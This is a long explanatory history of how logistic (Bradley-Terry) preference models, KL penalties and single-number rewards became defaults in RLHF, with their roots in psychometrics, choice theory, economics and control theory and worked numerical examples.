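# How logistic preference models, KL penalties and single-number rewards became defaults in AI alignment training

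## The three defaults and what it means for one to be entrenched

In alignment training, developers shape a language model's behavior to suit its users. This is necessary because pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a model only to continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with unrelated facts and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, the same model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

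The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The method became famous when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. As of 2026, developers use it as one of several stages, along with training on problems whose answers a program can check.

To train a model on human judgments, developers have to express those judgments mathematically, and most make the same three choices. They assume a logistic formula for how people choose between two answers, penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, and represent the quality of an answer as a single number. Each choice is a default, meaning a training pipeline uses it unless someone decides otherwise.

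### The pipeline

RLHF has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate good answers to sample prompts, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Next, the tuned model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and human annotators mark which they prefer. Developers use the resulting preference pairs, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, to train a second network, the reward model, to score any response. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

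### The formulas, with one worked example

The logistic formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks item A over item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score that can take any value, the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B for prompt $x$ becomes

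$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The link function, σ, turns a difference in scores into a probability. When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. When the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of judgments will favor the higher-scoring response, and when they differ by 2, it predicts 88%. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. To fit the reward model, developers minimize the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

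The single number is $r(x,y)$, the scalar reward for response $y$. Developers usually obtain it by attaching a small linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's final internal state into one value, which has to reflect everything that swayed the annotators, whether accuracy, tone or length.

The penalty enters in the reinforcement learning step. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model that training started from, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

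$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, developers subtract this penalty from the reward, so that a response's reward becomes $r - \beta(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

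Suppose a response scores 2.0 and the policy has become about 148 times as likely to write it as the reference was. The log-ratio is then 5 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). The penalty is 0.1 at β = 0.02, leaving a score of 1.9, and 0.5 at β = 0.1, leaving 1.5. A plainer response that scores 1.6 and whose probability has not changed would therefore rank below the first response at the smaller β but above it at the larger one. So β affects which answers the training favors, as well as how fast the model changes. Its meaning also depends on the logistic model, because β sets the penalty in reward points per nat, and under Bradley-Terry one point multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by about 2.7.

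### What makes them convenient

The logistic loss is convex in the scores, so an optimizer that could adjust the scores freely would not get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. That guarantee does not extend to the weights of the neural network that produces the scores. A more practical advantage is that the slope of the loss, which pushes the two scores apart, is equal in size to the probability the model still gives to the wrong response. This is 0.27 when the model gives the right response 73%, and 0.12 when it gives it 88%, so pairs the model has already learned have less effect on training. The loss also takes only one line of code.

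With the KL penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what this makes possible. One can solve the formula for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, which yields direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

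The formula also shows how strongly the objective can amplify a preference. Suppose the reference policy finds two responses equally likely, and their scores are one point apart. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who preferred it. At β = 0.1, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. A training run may not reach those odds, but the objective rewards moving toward them, so a preference held by about three in four annotators can become a near certainty in the model.

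A single-number reward suits policy gradient methods, the algorithms that usually carry out the reinforcement learning. They sample a response, compute the change in the network's weights that would make it more likely, and multiply that change by the reward. If a response had separate scores for accuracy and kindness, someone would first have to decide how much each should count in order to combine them into one number.

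### Three grounds for a default

Convenience is a respectable reason to adopt a formula, since a method nobody can get to run is useless, but it doesn't show whether the formula is right. A stronger reason is a theorem showing that the formula follows from stated axioms, though the axioms then have to be defended. The strongest is a comparison that fits the default and a rival to the same judgments, keeps the rest of the pipeline fixed, and tests which gives the better model.

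In the theorem behind the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a hidden reward, which annotators perceive with some random error. If the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the logistic formula follows exactly, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. Other error distributions give other link functions, so the theorem supports the default only as far as real annotators err in this way. The formula also limits which preferences the model can represent. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model requires that 88% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60%, no set of scores can reproduce the data and the model is misspecified. The model also cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this restriction as the motive for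 methods that treat preference learning as a game.

The usual justification for the scalar reward is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), a single utility function can represent them, and rational choice means maximizing its expected value. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert says that RLHF relies on this result but argues that essentially none of the axioms hold there. Annotators' preferences drift while they work, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can form cycles when the answers are complex. The theorem also concerns one person's preferences, whereas a reward model pools those of many people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry reward learning can violate natural axioms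 for combining people's rankings, and that DPO inherits the problem.

The KL penalty is a different case. Its exact formula describes the best policy once someone has decided to penalize drift, but doesn't justify that decision. Lambert's textbook gives a practical reason for it. The starting model already has valuable abilities, the reward model is an imperfect proxy, and too much optimization will keep raising the score after real quality has stopped improving, a failure known as overoptimization. Developers can test this claim about training by lowering β or removing the penalty.

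The same textbook calls the logistic forms "a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well". That judgment comes from experience and deserves some weight. But a successful RLHF run is evidence for all the design choices together, so it can't show that another link function, or a reward with several components, would have done worse.

### A diagnosis of inheritance

Where the comparisons are missing, history may explain how a choice was adopted. In the best-known argument of this kind, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) warned that "vestigial assumptions inherited from earlier technologies" could return as blind spots in RLHF. On their account, the optimization methods come from control theory, where success has a clear definition. For example, a designer can reward a thermostat for every moment the room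 is within two degrees of the target, and that reward is the goal, or very nearly. A reward model for language has no such target, only a record of which answers some annotators liked, yet the methods used to maximize the reward are much the same.

Lambert and colleagues mainly distinguish between costs, rewards and preferences. Engineers measure costs in physical systems. The word "reward" comes from the psychology of animal learning, and economists and philosophers have argued for centuries over what a preference is and whether anyone can measure it. RLHF treats the three as interchangeable. Lambert and colleagues also separate assumptions, which are stated openly in a theoretical literature, from presumptions, which practitioners act on without stating them. For example, it is an assumption that people's preferences can be measured at all, and a presumption that pairwise choices are an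 adequate basis for human values.

This is an interpretation of intellectual history, without experiments, and it applies far more to the scalar reward and the pairwise comparison than to the KL penalty. It raises the right empirical questions, such as whether developers should try other preference models, but doesn't answer them. A borrowed assumption also isn't necessarily harmful. Lambert's 2026 lecture repeats the diagnosis and describes pairwise comparison as "a convention, not a law", but adds that richer kinds of feedback are harder to collect and see little extensive use, which would be a sound reason to keep the convention.

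### Path dependence and its critics

Economists have argued since the 1980s about a similar question, whether the survival of an early choice shows that it was good. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the typewriter keyboard to argue that it does not. He called a sequence of events path-dependent when remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on the outcome. The QWERTY layout grew out of efforts to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming. The United States had hardly more than 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s, and better engineering soon removed the jams. But by then touch typing had arrived, and its teachers had adapted it to QWERTY. David argued that three conditions locked the layout in: keyboards and typists' skills had to match, each new user made the system cheaper for the next, and typists could not easily unlearn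 what they knew.

The economist Brian Arthur supplied the general model. Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, opens with an island where cars are introduced and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets ahead by chance, everyone else adopts it, though it may not be the better one. Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows that the result can be inefficient even when every individual chooses sensibly. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the numbers. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten adoptions. Each newcomer compares the current payoffs and picks A. After ninety adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 with the same number of adoptions.

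In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak layout. They concluded that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguishes three cases in which an early choice persists. The choice may do no harm. It may turn out to be regrettable, although nobody could have known better at the time. Or people may have known of a better, feasible option and failed to take it. Only the third case is an avoidable error, and they thought it rare because anyone who sees the better option can profit by moving others to it.

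The dispute over QWERTY was never fully settled. Puffert recounts that Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies putting Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, but never answered David's account of how typing lessons spread QWERTY. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Galbraith and Kay (2025) still call QWERTY's inferiority a misconception. The critics seem to have the stronger case on the keyboard's quality, but David's account of how it spread still stands.

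Machine learning fits both sides of this argument. Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes research ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software, and *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study, found that shared software has a similar effect in language research. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) also points to high switching costs. A loss function has no owner who would profit from promoting a better one, which matches Arthur's model and rules out the critics' remedy, since that remedy depends on such an owner. But researchers win attention by publishing new methods, so a default with a clearly better rival ought to attract challengers.

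The keyboard dispute raises two questions about each training default: whether anyone compared it with alternatives, and whether practice changed when evidence arrived. If a default does better than the alternatives, keeping it is justified even if it was adopted by accident. If it does worse and remains in use, it may be an avoidable error, unless the effort and expense of switching would outweigh the benefit. A default is entrenched if it persists because changing it is difficult or expensive, or because nobody has considered changing it, whether or not the evidence favors it. By this definition, QWERTY would be entrenched even if it were the best keyboard layout. Some defaults are also easier to change than others. A developer can switch off the KL penalty by setting β to zero, while replacing pairwise comparisons requires collecting new judgments from annotators.

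## Choice models, control theory and single-number rewards before deep learning, 1927–2016

All three defaults are older than deep learning. Their inventors were working on other problems, such as grading handwriting, rating chess players and forecasting which routes drivers would take. Some inventors also described when their formulas should fail.

### Thurstone, Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry

An older alternative to the logistic model dates from 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. People who compare the same two specimens on different occasions don't always give the same answer, and he used that inconsistency as his measure. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* assumes that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time, and that the judge picks whichever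 specimen makes the better impression at that moment. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the share of judgments favoring one specimen over another shows how far apart the two are. In the simplest version, impressions of different specimens are independent and vary equally, so a specimen that wins 73% of its comparisons with another is about 0.87 standard deviations ahead.

Thurstone adopted the normal curve by definition, without proof that it was right. He spaced the scale so that one observer's impressions were normally distributed. He thought experiments could test this choice, because the spacing that suits one specimen should also suit its neighbors, and he suggested rectangular and triangular curves as alternatives. "Lacking such proof", he kept the normal curve because its scale values agreed closely with the data. For a group of judges, however, he treated normality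 as an assumption, which was safe unless the group had split "in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". He also wrote that nobody should assume equal variation for all specimens without an experimental test.

A standard reward model makes similar assumptions about annotators. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to quality scores whose distribution has one peak and a fixed shape, so it cannot represent annotators whose judgments split into two groups.

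The logistic formula came from chess. Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others, which makes a simple count of points unfair. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), he gave each player an unknown strength and predicted results with the formula now named after Bradley and Terry. He then looked for the strengths that made the observed results most probable, as Glickman (2013) explains in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*. At that solution, every player's expected number of wins equals the number actually won, an attractive property that models based on the normal curve lack.

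Zermelo found the strengths by repeated correction. If player $i$ has $w_i$ wins and has met player $j$ in $n_{ij}$ games, the new strength is

$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(u_i+u_j)},$$

and one repeats the step until the numbers settle. Analysts still commonly use this procedure almost a century later, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), which offers an equally simple alternative that is over a hundred times faster in some cases.

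Few people noticed Zermelo's model at the time. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, a short article from 2000, attributes this to the laborious arithmetic and a poor explanation. Zermelo did not stress that the ratio of two strengths gives the odds of winning, and he missed that taking logarithms puts the strengths on a linear scale. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952 while working on how to rank experimental treatments. They did recommend taking logarithms, and a reward model's scores are logarithms of this kind.

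### Luce's axiom and Gumbel noise

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad, that ratio should stay the same when the restaurant adds a pie.

The formula follows in a few steps. Take any option $o$ as a standard, and let $v(a)$ be the odds that a person picks $a$ over $o$. On a menu of $a$, $b$ and $o$, the odds of $a$ against $o$ are still $v(a)$ and those of $b$ against $o$ are still $v(b)$, so the odds of $a$ against $b$ must be $v(a)/v(b)$. By the axiom, these odds hold on every menu that includes both. The probabilities on any menu $S$ are therefore proportional to $v$, and since they add up to one,

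$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} v(b)}.$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If $a$ beats the standard at odds of 3 to 1 and $b$ beats it at 2 to 1, then $a$ beats $b$ at 3 to 2, or 60% of the time.

Thurstone's picture of noisy impressions also leads to this formula if, as mentioned earlier, the noise has a Gumbel distribution. The chance of an error below $y$ is then $\exp(-e^{-y})$. Suppose A's perceived quality is $r_A$ plus such an error, and B's is $r_B$ plus another, independent one. To find the chance that A looks better, take each level $t$ that A might reach, multiply its probability by the chance that B falls below $t$, and add up the results. With the substitution $u = e^{-t}$, the sum becomes

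$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^\infty e^{r_A}\, e^{-e^{r_A}u}\, e^{-e^{r_B}u}\, du = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

*Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a University of Chicago handout, notes that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same spread is also a Gumbel variable. A set of competing options therefore behaves like a single option with the score $\log \sum_j e^{r_j}$, and the formula extends to any number of options.

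The economist Daniel McFadden proved the converse. If the errors are independent and share one distribution, Luce's formula holds only when that distribution is Gumbel, as *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden 1976) reports. This result needs menus with more than two options, because a pairwise comparison depends only on the difference between two errors, and other distributions also produce logistic differences. So even pairwise data that fitted the logistic curve perfectly would not show that annotators make Gumbel errors. Psychologists worked on this kind of ambiguity for years, studying which noise models cannot be told apart using choice data, and *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott 1980) extended that study to rankings.

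The noise can also be interpreted in two ways. Thurstone had in mind a single person whose impressions vary. McFadden showed that the same mathematics describes a population of people with fixed but different tastes, each of whom chooses once. He liked this reading because it makes every individual rational. If 73% of judgments favor a response, a reward model's fitted score is the same whether every annotator is wavering or about a quarter of them firmly disagree with the rest.

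### Logistic or normal?

Stretching the normal curve's scale by a suitable constant brings it within 0.01 of the logistic curve everywhere. Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, traces the best constant, 1.702, to a 1952 derivation by Haley. In the earlier example with two 73% preferences in a row, the logistic model predicts 88.1% for A over C, and the normal curve predicts 89.1%. Even if the other two percentages were known exactly, an experimenter would need nearly 4,000 judgments of A against C to make that gap twice the standard error.

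*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) confirms that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The statistician Hal Stern built a family of models that includes both as special cases, each with a different value of one parameter, according to *Paired comparison model* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*.

The curves do differ at the extremes. When one option leads by three units on the normal scale, the lower-scored option wins about once in 740 comparisons under the normal model and about once in 166 under the rescaled logistic model. This is a reason to prefer the logistic curve in training if annotators sometimes press the wrong button. On a mislabeled pair, the logistic loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the scores, whereas the normal loss grows with its square, so a few such errors can distort the normal model's fit more.

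The historical argument for the logistic model was mostly about computation. Thurstone had called the labor of building a large scale with one version of his equation "almost prohibitive". By 1976 analysts had several curves to choose from, including an arctangent and a straight line. McFadden attributed the logistic curve's popularity to its strictly concave log-likelihood, which let programs find the best fit efficiently. With correlated normal errors, each probability requires an integral over several dimensions. He judged this easy for three options, demanding for four or five, and impractical beyond that.

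McFadden wrote a program for the logistic model in 1965, prompted by Phoebe Cottingham's question of how officials select highway routes. His survey lists five programs by name or author and mentions several commercial ones. One of the five was available to any planner who had the US Department of Transportation's urban planning package. McFadden later described his contribution in Access Magazine as "a practical way" to put the ideas of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce into empirical models.

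These savings came mainly in choices among several options. With only two, the normal model takes a single function call, and its log-likelihood is also concave. A reward model that learns from pairs therefore gains little from the feature that made the logistic formula so useful to economists. It probably loses little either, because the two curves are so close. Both models also assume that each item has one score and that only the difference between scores matters, which is more restrictive than the choice of curve.

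### Near-duplicates and cycles

The economist Gérard Debreu criticized Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a music lover picks a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. A shop then adds a recording of the same symphony under another conductor, which the music lover likes equally well. In Luce's model the strengths are now 3, 2 and 2, so the chance of choosing Debussy drops from 3/5 to 3/7, and the music lover now picks Beethoven more often than Debussy. One would expect the two symphony recordings to split Beethoven's original 40% instead.

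McFadden discusses the same problem with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in color. If people split evenly when choosing between the pony and either bicycle, then with all three on offer, 1/2 would naturally be expected to choose the pony and 1/4 each bicycle. Luce's formula gives 1/3 for each option. Replacing the logistic curve with a simple normal one does not help, because any model that uses only average scores, without accounting for how similar the options are, gives the same kind of wrong prediction. Letting errors be correlated across similar options fixes this but brings back the integrals that take a lot of computation.

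The problem can also arise in training on pairs, even though it never offers three responses at once. Luce and Patrick Suppes published an example in 1965 that uses only pairs, and credited it to the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy cannot decide between a pony and a bicycle. The dealer then brings out the same bicycle with a speedometer. The boy would choose it over the plain one almost every time, say 99 times in 100, but he still cannot decide between it and the pony. Because he was undecided between the pony and the plain bicycle, the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores, which implies that he would choose the better bicycle over the pony 99% of the time. The same could happen with two drafts of one answer, the second with a typo corrected, and another answer that takes a different approach.

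A more radical failure is a cycle. For *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles. From the first to the last, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 and the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00, both in equal steps. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the shaded part of a disc, so neighboring chances were hard to tell apart. Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed some tendency toward intransitive choice. These eight then judged each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times.

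Most of the eight participants tended to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the odds of winning were close, and the one with the better odds when they were far apart. They preferred each gamble to the next one in the series, but preferred the last to the first. A second experiment, in which people chose between fictitious college applicants scored on intellect, emotional stability and social skill, produced similar cycles. To explain the cycles, Tversky proposed that people ignore small differences on the most important attribute until they add up to a large one.

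Tversky's evidence for cycles is weaker than its fame suggests. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed his gambling data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight participants. Tversky had also selected participants and options that were likely to produce cycles. His experiments are good evidence that cycles can occur when options differ on several attributes, as a language model's answers do, but they can't be used to estimate how common cycles are.

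### The axioms behind a single number

Economists had a separate reason to describe preferences with one number. The idea of weighing a good by its probability goes back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which Lambert and colleagues take as an early source of today's reward functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave it an axiomatic basis in the 1940s. Their four axioms concern one agent who chooses between lotteries, that is, between outcomes with stated probabilities:

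- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and may be indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

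For such an agent, one can set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The utility of any outcome in between is then the probability at which the agent finds it equally good to have that outcome for certain or to take a gamble between the best outcome, with that probability, and the worst. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

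Many people violate the independence axiom in a problem that Maurice Allais published in 1953. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If both options lose an 89% chance of $1 million, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and they switch to the larger prize.

Even for an agent who satisfies every axiom, the resulting utilities differ from a reward model's scores, because utilities come from choices between lotteries, whereas Bradley-Terry scores come from how often people choose one definite answer over another. Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 3. Training to maximize the expected score favors an even gamble between the worst and best responses, which averages 1.5, over always giving the middle one. But the annotators never compared gambles, and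 they might well prefer the reliable middle response.

The axioms don't cover averages over several people either, because each person's utilities have their own arbitrary unit. Suppose Ann gives response A a utility of 1 and response B a utility of 0, while Ben does the reverse, so the totals are equal. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, they describe his choices just as well, but B's total is now ten times A's. Ann's and Ben's choices between lotteries don't determine how to convert one person's unit into the other's. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if the group's preferences also satisfy the axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Choosing the weights still requires a judgment about how to compare people. Lambert and colleagues mention this line of work as a reply to the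 impossibility theorems of social choice, one that depends on such comparisons being possible.

A group can also violate the transitivity axiom even when all its members satisfy it. If one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

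### What Bellman's equation needed

Engineers needed a single number for a more practical purpose. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way to plan a long series of decisions by solving a short problem at each step. The value of a situation $s$ is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes next:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

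Here $a$ is an action, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next situation and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Taking the maximum requires ranking all possible totals, which is straightforward when each total is a single number. With separate rewards for speed and safety, some plans would be faster and others safer, and the planner would have to keep every plan that no other plan beats on both counts. The number of such plans can grow very quickly. Reinforcement learning adopted this equation and its scalar reward, and Richard Sutton later proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that such a reward can express any goal.

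However, RLHF hardly uses the recursion. Lambert and colleagues point out that RLHF treats a whole response as one action and applies no discount, which leaves a single decision per prompt. A scalar reward still suits policy gradient methods, but RLHF largely lacks the planning problem that made the scalar so useful to Bellman.

### Control with a KL cost

The maximum in Bellman's equation is expensive, because a solver has to search over actions in every situation. In *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2006), Emanuel Todorov found a class of problems in which the search disappears. The system has passive dynamics $p(s' \mid s)$, which describe how it moves when nobody steers it. The controller may choose any other transition probabilities $u(s' \mid s)$, but pays a cost $q(s)$ for being in a state plus the KL divergence of $u$ from $p$. The lowest achievable total cost is

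$$v(s) = \min_u \Big[ q(s) + \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) + \sum_{s'} u(s' \mid s)\, v(s') \Big].$$

Calculus gives the best choice directly: $u^*(s' \mid s)$ is proportional to $p(s' \mid s)\, e^{-v(s')}$. If we put this back into the equation and write $z(s) = e^{-v(s)}$, we get

$$z(s) = e^{-q(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, z(s').$$

The equation no longer contains a minimum and is linear in its unknowns, so standard linear algebra can solve it. Suppose the present state has no cost, and a system left alone is equally likely to move to a state with a future cost of 0 or one with a future cost of 2. Its expected cost without control is 1. The best controller steers it to the zero-cost state 88% of the time, which reduces the expected total cost to 0.57, including a KL penalty of 0.33.

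Hilbert Kappen, a physicist, had reached a similar result for continuous motion in *Linear Theory for Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2005). In his problems, control and random noise act on the system through the same channels, and control effort has a quadratic cost whose size depends on the noise. Under those conditions, a logarithmic transformation makes the nonlinear control equation linear, and one can estimate its solution by averaging over many simulated random paths of the uncontrolled system. The quadratic cost is a KL divergence between the distributions of controlled and uncontrolled paths.

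The same exponential formula also appears in work on learning rewards from behavior. Many reward functions and many policies can explain a set of demonstrations, so Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing between them in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). The rule considers the distributions over paths that match the demonstrations on chosen features and selects the one with the highest entropy, which is also the one with the smallest KL divergence from a uniform distribution. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a path is then proportional to $e$ raised to its reward, so the odds between two paths depend only on the difference in their rewards, as in Luce's model. Ziebart and colleagues used the method to learn the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. Inverse reinforcement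 learning is closely related to fitting a reward model, but Lambert and colleagues observe that the RLHF literature seldom mentions it.

The optimal policy in RLHF has the same mathematical form as Todorov's solution, with a language model in place of the passive dynamics, but the reason for the penalty is different. Todorov and Kappen used the KL term to represent effort. They chose it because it made the problem solvable, even though it excluded problems whose costs have another form. They treated their state costs as the true costs and were not trying to protect a system from an unreliable reward. When researchers later applied KL control to neural sequence models, the closed-form solution still applied, but the claim that the penalty limits overoptimization needed separate evidence.

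### Learning from preferences without a settled formula

By about 2010 some researchers were training agents on comparisons because they found numerical rewards hard to write down. They often used a simulated cancer trial as an example. An earlier study had assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death, and nobody could say why that was the right number. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues avoided using such a number. Their method simulated the outcomes of different actions, compared them, and trained a model to rank the actions available in each state. A treatment that kept the patient alive ranked above one that did not, and nobody had to specify by how much.

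Others did learn a score, but not always with the logistic loss. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag (2011) used a ranking version of the support vector machine. Its hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}))$, is zero when the preferred behavior scores at least one point higher, and it does not model how often a judge would choose either behavior. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012) used Thurstone's normally distributed noise to model comparisons between short stretches of behavior.

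A ranking needs no arbitrary numbers, but it can't express how much worse one outcome is than another, which matters when an agent has to take risks. The hinge loss stops adjusting pairs that the model already separates well, but its scores have no probabilistic meaning. The normal and logistic models provide probabilities if their assumptions hold. Experiments of this period often relied on a few dozen comparisons, far too few to distinguish the normal and logistic curves. A researcher who picked the logistic model in 2016 could justify the choice by its convenience and long use, but had very little evidence from reinforcement learning.

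## First use with neural networks: what was tested and what was assumed, 2016–2019

The KL penalty entered deep learning in a network that wrote melodies. The logistic loss came in with experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, which used it to fit a single score to human choices and trained agents to maximize that score. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI combined the penalty, the loss and the single score to train a language model.

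### Keeping a melody writer close to its training data

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, started with a recurrent neural network that had learned to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. Its own melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to runs that repeated one note too often. They wanted to correct such faults with reinforcement learning without erasing what the network had learned from real songs. So they froze one copy of it, $p$, and trained another, $q$, to maximize

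$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[r(\tau)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\tau$ is a melody, $r$ is its reward and $c$ is a constant. Multiplying everything by $c$ gives the RLHF objective, with $c$ as β and the frozen copy as the reference policy.

Jaques and colleagues took their mathematics from the KL control of Todorov and Kappen, but the penalty no longer represented effort. They wrote their reward by hand from the rules in a composition textbook and called it an incomplete measure of success. They argued that designers often cannot fully trust such rewards and that data alone is also flawed, so training should use both. They also wanted varied melodies, which the KL term encourages because it contains the entropy of $q$.

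Jaques and colleagues combined the rules into a single reward by adding them up with weights they chose themselves. A note repeated too often subtracted 100 points, while a unique highest or lowest note added 3. With $c = 0.5$, the value they preferred by ear, a reward of 3 multiplies a melody's odds under the ideal policy by about 400, and a penalty of 100 practically rules the melody out. In line with these weights, repeated notes almost vanished, but the share of melodies with a unique highest note fell from 65% to below 60%, which the researchers attributed to the small reward.

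To see what the penalty contributed, they also trained a model on the music rules alone, then used the frozen network to calculate the probability of each model's notes. The rules-only model's notes had an average probability of about 2.6%, roughly the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. All three versions of Sequence Tutor scored higher, but their training had rewarded them for this same quantity. The result therefore shows that the penalty limited drift, but gives little evidence about whether it improved the music.

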